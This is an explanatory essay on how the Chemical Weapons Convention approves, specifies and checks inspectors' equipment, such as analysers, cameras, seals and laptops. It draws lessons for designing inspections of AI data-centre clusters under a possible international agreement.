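# Approval and host checks of inspection equipment under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what they offer for AI clusters

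## What inspectors carry, and what each side fears from it

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and gives international inspectors the right to visit government and industrial sites to check that its members comply. The inspectors bring their own equipment, from notebook computers to chemical analysers. Because one side owns this equipment and uses it on the other side's premises, the treaty regulates it in some detail, from the list of types that all members approve to the check on arrival. People who design inspections of AI data centres now face much the same problem, except that the secrets are easier to copy and inspectors can tell almost nothing about what the machines are doing by looking at them.

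### Inspections in the chemical industry

The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its members agree never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must also destroy their stocks, and destroy or convert the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the treaty. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors and keeps their equipment. Each member state has a National Authority, a government office that deals with the OPCW and receives the inspectors.

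The treaty covers ordinary chemical companies because many chemicals that could go into a weapon also have peaceful uses. It sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules, outlined in the UK government's guide for firms that may receive inspectors, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 those with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in bulk. Firms declare what they make and handle, and the OPCW chooses sites to inspect from these declarations, based on the risk each site poses and the time since its last inspection. For example, a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in a year is open to inspection.

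A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice. Usually two to four inspectors land at a designated airport, the point of entry, where British officials check their papers and equipment before escorting them to the plant. Company staff brief the team for up to three hours on the layout, the products and the safety rules. The team then walks through production plants, control rooms, laboratories and warehouses, and afterwards reviews the company's records. All this may take up to 96 hours, plus up to a day for a report of preliminary findings, which the company and the officials read in draft. Schedule 3 sites get five days' notice and a visit of no more than 24 hours. A state that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at 12 hours' notice, though according to the guide none has yet done so.

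The inspectors have to check that the declared tonnages are right and that nothing has gone missing. They also have to check that the site holds no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, makes none. Records help little with the second check, because a company with something to hide would leave it out of its books. Visual inspection doesn't help much either, because one colourless liquid looks much like another. The team may therefore ask for samples, which site staff draw while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse them on site where they can. The UK government tells companies to expect a request for about 20 square metres of laboratory space for this work, and warns that the machines may have to run overnight.

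A plant may well have a good analyser that the inspectors may ask to use, but the company they are checking bought, maintains and calibrates it, so a reassuring result is only as trustworthy as the company. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore forbids the inspected state from restricting approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary for the inspection, except as the check at the point of entry allows.

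### Two fears about one notebook computer

Inspectors take samples only occasionally, but they routinely use a notebook computer. That computer is enough to illustrate the concerns of both the inspectors and the host, meaning the inspected state together with the facility it answers for.

At a Schedule 2 plant, the team uses the records to calculate a mass balance, which compares what came in with what went out. Suppose the plant began the year with 5 tonnes of a chemical and bought 40. It used 30, sold 8 and has 7 left, so all 45 tonnes are accounted for. If somebody had diverted 3 tonnes to a weapons workshop, only 4 would be left and the total would fall 3 tonnes short. But if somebody had also tampered with the inspectors' spreadsheet so that it added 3 tonnes to consumption, the total would come to 45 and the inspectors would find nothing missing.

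Inspectors fear that somebody has altered their instruments. The treaty requires the Secretariat to protect approved equipment against unauthorised alteration. According to the British guide, the equipment travels in sealed holdalls, and at the plant the team asks for a lockable room, which it locks and seals every time it leaves, including overnight.

A cheat can also get a false result without tampering with the computer, by feeding it false records, and seals do nothing to prevent this. To detect it, inspectors need several sources that a cheat would have to falsify consistently. The OPCW's *Schedule 2 PIB guidelines*, written for companies preparing their briefing, list annual and monthly summaries among the records that inspectors ask for. They also list batch records, daily inventories and on-screen data, which inspectors use to cross-check the recording system itself.

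The inspectors' notebook computer has a disk, and may also have a microphone, a camera and a radio. Over several days the disk fills with production figures, sales invoices and flow diagrams, some of which a competitor would pay for. The host fears that the computer will record more than the inspection needs, or transmit data off the site. In the United States the concern extends beyond trade secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* promises companies that the government will also keep national security information and export-controlled military technology from the inspectors.

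The treaty makes this fear harder to ease because it also protects the inspectors' privacy. Their papers and correspondence are inviolable, like a diplomat's, and they may send coded messages to and receive them from The Hague throughout their stay. Approved equipment is also inviolable, except where the treaty provides otherwise, so the host cannot simply take the notebook away and search it. In return, the host may watch everything the team does and ask for copies of the data it gathers. At the end of an inspection in Britain, officials also check that the team has erased its hard drives.

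These protections conflict. A technician who could examine the notebook thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden recorder could probably also install a false program. If the inspectors let nobody else touch the machine, the host has to take their word for what is inside. Most arrangements for inspection equipment, in chemistry and elsewhere, are meant to give each side enough access to settle its own fear, but not enough to do what the other side fears.

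Photography has a solution of this kind. Under the treaty, inspectors can have the host's representatives take the pictures they want, so they do not need to carry a camera around the plant. The inspectors decide whether a picture shows what they asked for and can have it retaken if not, and each side keeps a copy. The treaty, which dates from the early 1990s, requires that instant prints be possible, so that both sides can look at the result before anyone leaves. The arrangement works because a person can compare a photograph with the thing it shows, which nobody can do with the contents of a hard disk.

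Hosts also protect themselves in ways that don't involve the inspectors' equipment, such as shrouding machinery, logging off computers and redacting documents. The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine concealment arouses suspicion and the company must still show that it complies.

### What an AI cluster is, and what there is to steal

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on clusters, which are groups of thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts a cluster as large if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, and notes that by early 2025 the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands. An agreement between states might limit what companies may train on such clusters, or require certain tests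 before a company releases a model widely.

Some of the checking would resemble chemical inspection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, describes international inspectors who visit data centres to count the chips and look for signs of tampering. But inspectors can learn very little about what the chips are computing by looking at the racks, which look the same whether they are running a permitted weather forecast or a forbidden training run. AI inspections would therefore rely far more than chemical ones on instruments, such as devices that copy network traffic or measure the chips' power use.

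The most valuable thing in an AI data center is usually the file that holds a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. By contrast, an inspector who leaves a chemical plant with its flow diagrams would still have to build a plant to use them. Baker and colleagues note that a host would also want to protect developers' algorithms and users' data.

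A state or company would let inspectors near its AI clusters mostly to get the same access to its rivals. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, because two states might both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet neither will hold back unless it can see the other doing so. US Vice President JD Vance raised the same problem when an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might not pause (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Companies also have a commercial motive. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that a developer could sell more if outsiders could confirm how its models behave and what happens to customers' data.

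None of this makes the secrets less sensitive. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will run AI on their own secrets, and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. The openness that would prove compliance may then also make a state less secure, a problem they call the transparency-security tradeoff.

### Air gaps and hash commitments

A host with secrets of this kind may put the cluster behind an air gap, meaning that it has no unmonitored connection to the outside world. In the strictest version, no cable leaves the building. A cluster that serves customers cannot work that way, so Cankaya and colleagues use a looser version, in which every link to the chips passes through a single monitored gateway. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that some data centres could be entirely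 air-gapped and release only minimal statements of compliance that the other side can verify. For the host, an inspector's instrument could breach the air gap, because it comes in from outside, touches the host's data, and then either it or its results leave.

One way to let less information out is to release a short fingerprint of the data, called a hash, and keep the data inside. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, which for the widely used SHA-256 is 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. In a hash commitment, the host first gives the inspectors the hash of, say, a log of everything the cluster did in March. When the inspectors ask to see the log in June, the host produces it in a protected room, where a computer calculates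 the hash again. If the two strings match, the log is the one that existed when the host made its commitment. To prepare two different logs with the same hash by trial and error, the host would need about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

If the data are easy to guess, the inspectors could hash one guess after another until a string matched, so the host first mixes a long random number into the data and keeps it secret until the log is opened. A more serious problem, this time for the inspectors, is that a host could leave a forbidden training run out of the log from the start and still pass, because a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the log since March. So it matters a great deal who computes the hash, from which data and on whose equipment.

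Papers on AI verification call the host the "prover" and the inspectors the "verifier", terms that Baker and colleagues take from computer security. The prover can be a company or a government, and when two states inspect each other, each is both prover and verifier. Cankaya and colleagues turn the two fears into requirements for their gateway. The prover must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic the gateway monitors, and the verifier must not be able to extract the prover's proprietary information from it. Harack points out that the verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who saw the questions beforehand could train the model to pass.

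Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

No AI agreement with inspections of this kind is in force. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Leading AI companies disagree about whether to slow down, and the agreement that several top executives signed when Trump convened them in September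 dealt mainly with self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

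## How equipment gets onto the approved list

A host has little say over approved equipment once the inspectors have landed, so member states exert most of their influence beforehand, in two stages. First the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, approves types of equipment, such as binoculars. The Secretariat then buys particular models and tells the members about them. Approving a new type has sometimes taken more than ten years, while a new model usually takes 30 days.

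### What the member states approve

Paragraph 27 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's general rules for inspections requires the Secretariat to draw up and update the list, subject to the Conference's approval. The Secretariat must consider safety at every type of facility where inspectors are likely to use the equipment, since a spark from a camera could ignite solvent vapour. Paragraph 28 lets the Secretariat choose individual items, but it should choose equipment designed for the specific kind of inspection as far as possible.

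The Conference adopted its first list on 23 May 1997, less than four weeks after the treaty entered into force, and replaced it on 30 November 2010. The current decision, the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), has 93 lines in six groups.

| Group | Lines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General inspection equipment | 16 | Tape measures, seals, cameras, binoculars |
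| Administrative equipment | 16 | Notebook computers, fax machines, satellite telephones, generators |
| Analytical equipment | 8 | Mass spectrometers, kits for collecting samples |
| Non-destructive evaluation | 5 | X-ray and ultrasonic equipment for examining closed munitions |
| Health and safety | 41 | Protective suits, gas detectors, safety shoes |
| Medical equipment | 7 | First-aid kits, patient monitors |

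Most of these lines would not worry a host, and nearly half of them are for equipment that protects inspectors from injury. Hosts have more reason to worry about the cameras, computers, telephones and analysers. The most revealing instrument is probably the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its ingredients and identifies each from the masses of its fragments.

The decision also limits what an analyser may record and sets requirements for ruggedness. Unless its own specification says otherwise, an item has to work between −25 and 45 °C. It also has to survive shaking equivalent to 400 km in a military truck and a 30 cm drop onto a hard surface. Manufacturers supply the test results, and the Secretariat certifies that a model meets the specification. Member states therefore approve a description and rely on the manufacturer and the Secretariat to ensure that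 the equipment matches it.

### From purchase to use

When the Secretariat has bought a model that it considers to fit an approved line, its head, the Director-General, sends all members a short notice. For example, the OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026), dated 16 April, lists four new items that the Secretariat intends to start using 30 days later. The Secretariat does not need any member's agreement. The Director-General sent 17 such notices between May 2020 and August 2025, about three a year. The Secretariat occasionally combines the notices into one table of everything it has bought, with the date each model became "legally deployable". The newest table is the OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2025).

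The digital camera took much longer to pass the first stage than the second. The 1997 list provided for an instant camera, which at the time meant a Polaroid. In October 1998 the Director-General asked the member states not to rule out digital ones. The OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998) explains why. A Polaroid is hard to fit into a protective bag, so both the camera and its prints become contaminated when used in a contaminated area. A digital camera works inside a bag, and a colour printer can produce the pictures immediately. A bagged film camera would also work, but somebody would have to develop the film, which could expose the host's secrets.

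The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can revise the specifications of existing entries on the approved list between meetings of the Conference. It dealt with the matter on 14 October 2008, almost exactly ten years later. On 20 November 2009 the Secretariat notified members of a Canon Ixus 100 IS camera with a waterproof case and a small photo printer. Inspectors could use the equipment from 20 December.

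Most of the recent purchases are ordinary goods. The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (23 April 2025) lists a backup power supply, a satellite telephone, two satellite trackers, gas-mask filters and cold-weather gloves. It also lists two more specialised items, an extension for a hand-held chemical weapons detector and a portable X-ray system that the Secretariat announced again because it had a new supplier. The four items of April 2026 were a magnifying glass, a wheeled bag, a head lamp and an Apple AirTag, a tag for finding lost belongings, which the Secretariat bought from the Dutch retailer Coolblue.

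Buying equipment this way helps security because someone who wanted to plant a bug would find it hard to predict which unit in a warehouse would go to the Secretariat. However, an online order does include a name and a delivery address.

The Secretariat is strict about identifying the equipment it buys by model, appearance and supplier. The spatulas in the sample-preparation kit have their own entries, with part numbers. The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (19 August 2025) notified members again of a Lenovo laptop whose appearance had changed slightly and a decontamination lotion that now came from a different supplier. In 2019 the Secretariat announced a Canon EOS 6D camera that was actually the Mark II version, so in August 2020 it issued a correction with a new starting date 30 days later.

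This makes sense for officials at an airport, who have to compare an object with its description. But the tables in the notices have no column for a software version. As far as the notices show, a laptop with a slightly different case needs a new announcement and another 30 days, while the Secretariat could replace all the software inside without telling anyone. This gap matters for an instrument in an AI cluster, because its software may determine whether its readings are true and what else it records.

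### Familiarisation and the right to refuse

The 30 days give each National Authority time to look at a new item. When the Conference adopted the 2010 list, it attached an understanding that every National Authority should have access to each item, and learn how inspectors will use it, long enough before its first use on that state's territory. A state denied this access may refuse to let inspectors use the item there. Each notice repeats the passage and names an official in The Hague whom authorities can contact.

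On the plain wording, a state gains the right to refuse an instrument only if it asks to see it and is denied. A state that examines the instrument and dislikes what it finds gains no such right. Under the decision, states are promised access to the item and its "operational characteristics", but not that their technicians may open the case, take a unit home or read the software. Officials can thus learn to recognise an instrument and understand its normal operation through familiarisation, but they would be unlikely to discover a hidden transmitter.

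The decision also does not define how much time is enough. The 30 days are the Secretariat's own practice, which took a few years to settle. In March 1999 it announced a Dell notebook computer only four days before the date of first use. Its first information package for National Authorities, issued in July 1999, covered equipment that had counted as deployable since the treaty entered into force more than two years earlier. Thirty days is plenty of time to examine simple equipment such as binoculars, but it might be short for an authority that wants its own chemists to study a mass spectrometer, especially if they first have to arrange a trip to the Netherlands.

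### How slowly the list changes

After the first year of inspections, a task force in the Secretariat found some basic gaps in the 1997 list. Inspectors had no approved clothing for rain or protection for their heads from the sun. They also needed duct tape to seal the gap between their gloves and protective suits against chemical agents. The Director-General put these items to the Conference in October 1998. A further submission to the Executive Council in April 1999 included duct tape, a sun hat, a miner's lamp and a compressor for refilling air cylinders. The Conference approved these four in November 2010, twelve years after the first request. The list still has no separate entry for rain clothing.

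Probably no government regarded duct tape as a threat. The OPCW's 2010 decision notes only that the four items "never" got approval, without giving a reason. One possible explanation is that they were proposed alongside equipment that hosts had obvious reasons to hesitate over. The 1998 proposal also included closed-circuit television for sites where states destroy their chemical weapons, and a tracking system that could report the location of sensitive items to The Hague by encrypted satellite link. Another proposed system would build a three-dimensional computer model of a plant from photographs and automatically flag any changes since the last inspection. If members treated the proposals as a package, doubts about these systems may have delayed approval of simple items such as duct tape and the sun hat. None of the three systems is on the 2010 list, and neither is the mobile telephone,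 which the Director-General requested at the same time.

The procedure is slow even when members want a change. In April 2008 a conference that reviews the treaty every five years called for a list that the OPCW could adjust promptly as items became obsolete. The Secretariat consulted its Scientific Advisory Board, which discussed the matter at two sessions, and circulated a draft in March 2010. After several states sent comments, the Secretariat issued a corrected version in September. The Council recommended it in October and the Conference adopted it at the end of November, more than two and a half years after the initial call. A single uncontroversial item can move faster. The Conference dealt with a temperature logger on 30 November 2004, and the Secretariat had a model ready for use by 2 March 2005.

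The list appears not to have changed since 2010. The April 2026 notice still relies on the 2010 decision, and all three notices from 2025 and 2026 have "N/A" for every item in the column for later changes to the specifications. The OPCW's table of November 2025 therefore still has a line for 35 mm cameras and film, although the Secretariat has retired the only model it bought under that line. It also has a line for portable fax machines, with a Samsung model from 2006 that the Secretariat has not marked as retired.

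Lines with a more general description have stayed usable for longer. The line "Computer (notebook/printer)" has covered computers from a 1990s Sceptre notebook to a current ThinkPad. In 1998, however, the Director-General asked the Conference to revise the line's detailed specification, because its 4 kg limit for notebook and printer together could rule out laser printers. An agreement on AI clusters would probably need similarly general descriptions, because a list that named today's network equipment could be out of date before the members finished negotiating it.

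### Broad devices under narrow descriptions

Because the list is frozen, the Secretariat fits new devices under existing entries, sometimes loosely. In 1998 the Director-General requested new items, including an acoustic coupler, which connects equipment to a telephone line through the handset. The coupler never got its own entry, but in March 2010 the Secretariat announced one as a component of the portable fax machine.

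More striking examples appear in an earlier edition of the Secretariat's table, the OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016). The entry for a "portable camcorder and player, analog or digital, with removable recording media" lists a Samsung Galaxy Tab 2 and an Apple iPad Mini alongside several Sony video cameras. The tablets were probably included as screens for cameras, since the Secretariat announced the Samsung in the same notice as a GoPro, a tiny video camera.

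But a tablet is a general-purpose computer with a camera, microphone and radio, and it runs whatever programs its owner installs. The requirement for removable media lets a host ask the inspectors to leave the tape or memory card behind, but the iPad Mini's storage is built in. The member states were almost certainly not thinking of such a device when they approved a camcorder.

The Secretariat has since retired both tablets, but other items still fit their categories only loosely. Since 2018, the line for instant cameras has included a LiveU LU200, a unit that broadcasters use to send live video over mobile telephone networks. The satellite trackers of April 2025 were listed under hand-held satellite telephones, and the AirTag of April 2026 was listed under "Global Positioning System", although it contains no satellite receiver. The AirTag emits a Bluetooth signal, and nearby Apple devices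 that detect it report it to Apple's servers along with their own position. The Secretariat may only want to find lost luggage, but a host with a secret site might object to a tag whose location is reported by its own staff's telephones.

The Secretariat told every member about each device and offered to show it to them, and nothing here suggests that it meant to spy on anyone. The problem is that the list identifies equipment by its common name. A narrow name soon becomes obsolete, and members need years to agree on a replacement, while a broad name allows devices with abilities that nobody considered. Requirements that state what an instrument must not be able to do, such as transmit by radio or keep data after the visit, would work better because they would apply to both camcorders and tablets.

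### Who keeps the equipment

Under paragraph 28, the Secretariat keeps custody of approved equipment and calibrates it. Custody helps the Secretariat meet its duty to prevent unauthorised alteration, because a host that is never alone with an instrument has little opportunity to tamper with it. The 2010 decision adds that equipment should have locks or seals where applicable.

The list also includes some protective devices, such as plastic seals for the transport cases. In August 2022 the Secretariat announced a new version of the seals that looked slightly different. In November 2022 it added a "secure bootable token", presumably a memory stick that can start a laptop without relying on the software on the laptop's own disk.

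The arrangement relies heavily on one organisation, the Secretariat, which chooses, calibrates and approves the instruments and looks after them between inspections. If somebody tampered with an instrument while the Secretariat held it, its seals and papers would still be genuine, so a host that checked them would not detect the tampering. Member states can accept this partly because the Secretariat works for all of them. Two rivals inspecting each other's AI clusters would have no shared custodian unless they set one up.

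A custodian of this kind is also a target. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that its military intelligence service had caught four Russian intelligence officers that April trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to its headquarters. Russia denied the accusation. The alleged target was the office network rather than the inspection equipment, but an intruder who gained control of the Secretariat's computers might be able to reach the laptops it prepares for inspectors.

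Custody also begins only on delivery, so it does not protect against a manufacturer that builds in a weakness beforehand. The Swiss firm Crypto AG, which supplied some of the Secretariat's encryption equipment, had for decades built weaknesses into machines it sold to governments.

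## What the specifications stop an instrument from doing

Custody protects an instrument from tampering, but a host also has reason to worry about an instrument that nobody has altered. A good chemical analyser can reveal a trade secret as easily as it detects a nerve agent. The OPCW's 2010 decision addresses this in its specifications, which fill more than 100 pages. Many cover matters such as the thickness of safety goggles, but those for cameras, computers and analysers also list things the equipment must not be able to do. Members publish the specifications because, according to a 2003 OPCW decision, this gives every state a chance to understand what the equipment can do.

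### Requirements for instruments in general

Under the general requirements in Annex 2 of the 2010 decision, an analyser must be able to record only the chemicals relevant to the inspection and to reduce its result to whether a scheduled chemical is present or absent. The host must be able to verify both abilities at the point of entry. The inspection team must be able to remove any detachable part that could retain chemicals or data from the site.

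Suppose a plant makes a flame retardant with a secret catalyst, and the inspectors analyse a drop of the product. An unrestricted instrument might show the retardant, the solvent, traces of the catalyst and impurities from which the inspectors could infer something about how the plant makes it. An instrument that meets Annex 2 would show only whether the drop contains a scheduled chemical. The rule on detachable parts covers chemicals as well as data because a laboratory could later learn secrets by analysing what a used filter has absorbed.

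The annex also protects the inspectors by requiring that an analyser be sensitive enough for its purpose and give few false results. The team must be able to confirm quickly in the field that the analyser still works with the restrictions in place. Otherwise, a host could ask for so much suppression that the analyser would miss a nerve agent.

Some of the wording is loose. The requirements apply to equipment other than analysers only "where possible", and protection against tampering is required only "when applicable". The specifications for individual items are more exact.

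### Ordinary devices with functions missing

Inspectors use a satellite positioning (GPS) receiver to confirm that they are at the right site. Its specification requires that it be unable to emit signals or connect to other equipment. These limits don't affect its function, since it only has to receive satellite signals and display a position. The inspectors' calculator must not be programmable, which also prevents them from using it to store production figures. The Secretariat uses the Casio fx-82MS, a school calculator. A suspicious host could buy the same model in a shop and take it apart, although this would not prove that the inspectors' own unit was identical.

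A digital camera must store its pictures on a removable card, and no data may remain in the camera once the card is out. The camcorder specification mentions removable recording media in its title but does not forbid a copy in the camcorder's own memory. It also requires sound recording from 30 Hz to 15 kHz, which covers most of what people can hear, so a host that admits a camcorder is also letting in a good microphone.

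The notebook computer also needs removable storage for at least 80 gigabytes of encrypted data. Encryption keeps the host from reading the inspectors' notes, but also from checking that the disk holds only what the inspection requires. The computer's hardware and software should be easy to compare with a "verified original", but the decision does not specify who verifies or keeps that original. It also does not forbid a camera, microphone or radio in the notebook, and it requires three USB ports, through which somebody could copy data to another device.

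The satellite telephone has to transmit, so its specification limits the signals it may send. The telephone may not send unauthorised signals without the host's consent, and the host must be able to verify that it sends none. It must also be able to restrict which numbers the team can call. The host can use a radio receiver to find out when the telephone transmits and on which frequency, but not what it sends, because the treaty allows the inspectors to use coded messages.

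Limiting transmission speed could also help protect an AI cluster, even if the host could not read the messages. The specification gives a data rate of 2,400 bits per second, probably as a minimum. At that speed, the terabyte of model weights from the earlier example would take about 106 years to send. The Cobham Explorer 710 terminal, which the Secretariat has been able to deploy since 2017 according to the OPCW's table of purchases, is roughly 200 times as fast and would need about six months.

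The specifications restrict safety equipment less. Inspectors in protective suits can collapse from heat, so the list includes a monitor worn underneath. It measures temperature, breathing, heart rate and movement, may transmit the readings by radio, and should be able to record them for later analysis. A hand-held detector used to verify compliance may store no data except for safety reasons. A host that examined every camera but not the medical kit could overlook a device that both records and transmits.

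### The mass spectrometer as a computer

In the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, the ingredients of a vaporised sample travel through a long, thin tube at different speeds and emerge one after another. The instrument breaks each ingredient into fragments, whose masses form a pattern that a computer can look up in a library. According to a poster by the OPCW's laboratory, the instrument typically detects a substance at about one part per million, or a gram in a tonne. Blum and Mamidanna (2014), in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, call it the workhorse of on-site analysis and say that most analyses under the treaty only have to establish whether a relevant chemical is present.

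The 2010 decision specifies this instrument largely as a computer system and divides the work among several machines. A dedicated processor runs the instrument, for example by heating the tube. Another processor collects the measurements and sends them for analysis to a portable computer with a removable hard disk. The specification forbids hidden data storage in hardware or software.

When the inspectors leave, all data that the instrument retains without power must be able to stay at the site in the joint custody of the Secretariat and the host, for instance in a container that both have sealed. Because the parts that hold data are separate from the controller, the inspectors can take the rest of the instrument with them. If one computer did everything, the host would have to either keep the whole instrument or let the data leave.

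Software then restricts what the analysts can find out. The hardware must be able to measure fragments from 10 to 500 daltons, a dalton being roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom. For each inspection, the software can narrow this range, lower the sensitivity and show only the presence or absence of relevant chemicals. It can also limit analysts to the OPCW's own database of mass spectra. Blum and Mamidanna report that this database held about 5,200 spectra in 2014, all for chemicals relevant to the treaty. Without this restriction, analysts can also use large commercial libraries, which cover all sorts of industrial chemicals.

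The Secretariat must certify the software for each type of inspection. The specification calls this certification "independent", but the Secretariat is independent only of the manufacturer. It employs the inspectors, so a host that distrusts them gains little from the certification. The OPCW's laboratory maintains and certifies the instruments under an international quality standard for laboratories. This is good evidence that the instruments measure correctly, but probably much weaker evidence that they do not secretly collect other information.

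The main weakness is that the hardware can still measure everything, so an altered program could display "absent" while saving the complete measurement. Joint custody would keep the saved data at the site, but only if both sides know about every memory in the instrument, which is why the ban on hidden storage matters. Yet the specification calls provisions against unauthorised changes to the software or the computer's components only "advisable".

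The restrictions can also hinder inspectors. The OPCW acknowledges in its poster that the restricted mode, which some companies require, may prevent analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample. One entry in Schedule 2 covers an unlimited number of related chemicals, so no library can contain them all. An analyst with the full data might notice and investigate a strong signal that matched nothing in the library. In the restricted mode that signal might not appear at all, so a result of "absent" means only that the instrument detected nothing on its list.

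A false positive would be worse for the host, which might be accused of making a chemical weapon because of an impurity. The host would struggle to dispute a result that shows only that a chemical is present. The inspectors therefore divide each sample into eight portions and leave one with the host, whose own chemists can analyse it.

The decision also covers an infrared spectrometer, which identifies a substance by the infrared light it absorbs. Its data must likewise be able to stay at the site in joint custody. The Conference adopted this requirement even though, according to a footnote, the available unit cannot meet it. Another clause requires the spectrometer's software to prevent tampering and to indicate any that occurs. No program can guarantee this on its own, because someone who replaces the program can make the replacement report no tampering.

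To check what is in a chemical shell without opening it, inspectors can use a neutron source. The neutrons make the contents emit gamma rays, whose energies reveal which elements are inside. The software may process and store only the energies that are relevant to the inspection. For X-ray images, the decision instead requires at least two identical pictures, so that each side can have one. This does not limit what the equipment records, but if either side later altered its picture, the other could produce an unaltered copy.

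### Seals that take 150 hours to repair

Seals protect rooms, containers and samples while nobody is watching them. Under the specification, a broken seal must take more than 150 hours to restore without the break being detected, though ideally nobody could restore it at all.

A seal must also have a unique signature that inspectors can record, for example in a photograph, and compare with the seal later. In a typical fibre-optic seal, a loop of many thin fibres passes through a lock, where a blade cuts some of them at random. When an inspector shines light into the loop, the intact fibres produce a pattern of dots that is very hard to copy.

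The 150-hour figure is most useful when an attacker has less time than that. A Schedule 2 inspection lasts at most 96 hours, so if the figure is right, someone who broke the seal on the inspectors' room on the first night could not finish repairing it before the inspectors left. The inspectors would still have to compare the seal with its record to detect the break. By contrast, a seal that stays on a cabinet for a year gives an attacker more than 8,700 hours. The specification calls for long-term seals to be "highly resistant to tampering", but gives no higher figure for them.

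The rule also doesn't specify how many attackers there are, what tools and skill they have, or whether practice on identical seals counts towards the 150 hours. An attacker might also prepare a counterfeit in advance. The rule requires the seal to resist counterfeiting but sets no time limit for this. An attacker could also leave the seal alone and remove the hinges from the door, which the rule doesn't cover.

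Even so, this is one of the more testable requirements in the decision, which states that the figure must be independently verifiable. A government could give its own experts some sample seals and a week to defeat them. If they succeeded, the government would know that the seal was inadequate, but a more skilled team might still succeed where they had failed.

The Secretariat has since retired the only fibre-optic seal it bought. The seals it still lists are mostly plastic strips for closing transport cases. Restoring or replacing one of these would probably not take six days.

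### Which limits a host could test

The rules limit four things: what an instrument senses, what it stores, what it sends, and what people can change in it.

| Limit | Examples | Possible test by the host | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Restricted library in the mass spectrometer | Analyse a known mixture and look for unrelated results | A full measurement that the software hides |
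| Storage | Removable camera card, detector without memory | Remove the card and try to retrieve a picture | A memory that the host does not know about |
| Sending | Silent GPS receiver, restricted telephone | Listen with a radio receiver | A transmitter that waits until after the test |
| Change | Non-programmable calculator, comparable software, seals | Compare the software with the original | An original that already contains a hidden function |

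Sending data is the easiest to control, because a radio signal has to leave the instrument. The host can monitor for radio signals throughout the visit or put the instrument in a room that blocks them, and neither requires knowledge of the electronics. Limits on storage are almost as easy to enforce if the host can keep every part that might hold data when the inspectors leave. Limits on sensing usually depend on software, which the host would have to examine. Comparing that software with an original helps only if the host trusts both the original and the machine used to compare them.

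When a host cannot test a limit, it has to rely on the supplier and the Secretariat. For example, nobody can rule out hidden memory by looking at a closed case. Suppliers must provide a description of the equipment and its main parts, a user manual and a repair manual, but the decision does not require circuit diagrams or software source code. The manufacturers' tests cover rain, blowing sand and sudden cold, but not hidden memory or unwanted radio signals.

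The notices to member states do not fill this gap, because they state that new items conform to the specifications without giving test results. The OPCW's notice of October 2023 included a Suunto A-30 compass. The specification calls for a lensatic compass, which has a sight and a lens for reading bearings, while the A-30 is a flat plastic compass for use on a map. The mismatch is harmless, but it suggests that the Secretariat does not apply every specification strictly.

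Other purchases break rules that protect the host, unless the Secretariat has modified them. One of its GPS receivers is the Garmin Montana 650, whose standard version has a USB port, a camera and a radio link to other Garmin receivers. The Nikon Coolpix W300 camera can store pictures in internal memory without a card. The AirTag's Bluetooth signal breaks the GPS specification's ban on emissions, although the Secretariat may regard the tag as an accessory that the specification doesn't cover. These discrepancies would be easy to find because all three devices are consumer goods with published descriptions. A custom-built instrument for an AI cluster would have no public description unless the parties required one.

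## The host's check at the point of entry

Specifications protect a host only if they match the instrument that arrives. Paragraph 29 of the treaty's inspection rules therefore lets the host examine each item when the team lands and reject any that do not match. This check works well against a wrong or substituted instrument but reveals little about a hidden function in one that matches its specifications exactly. The OPCW may have had this problem with its own encryption equipment, which it bought from a firm that US intelligence secretly owned.

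### What officials may do with an instrument

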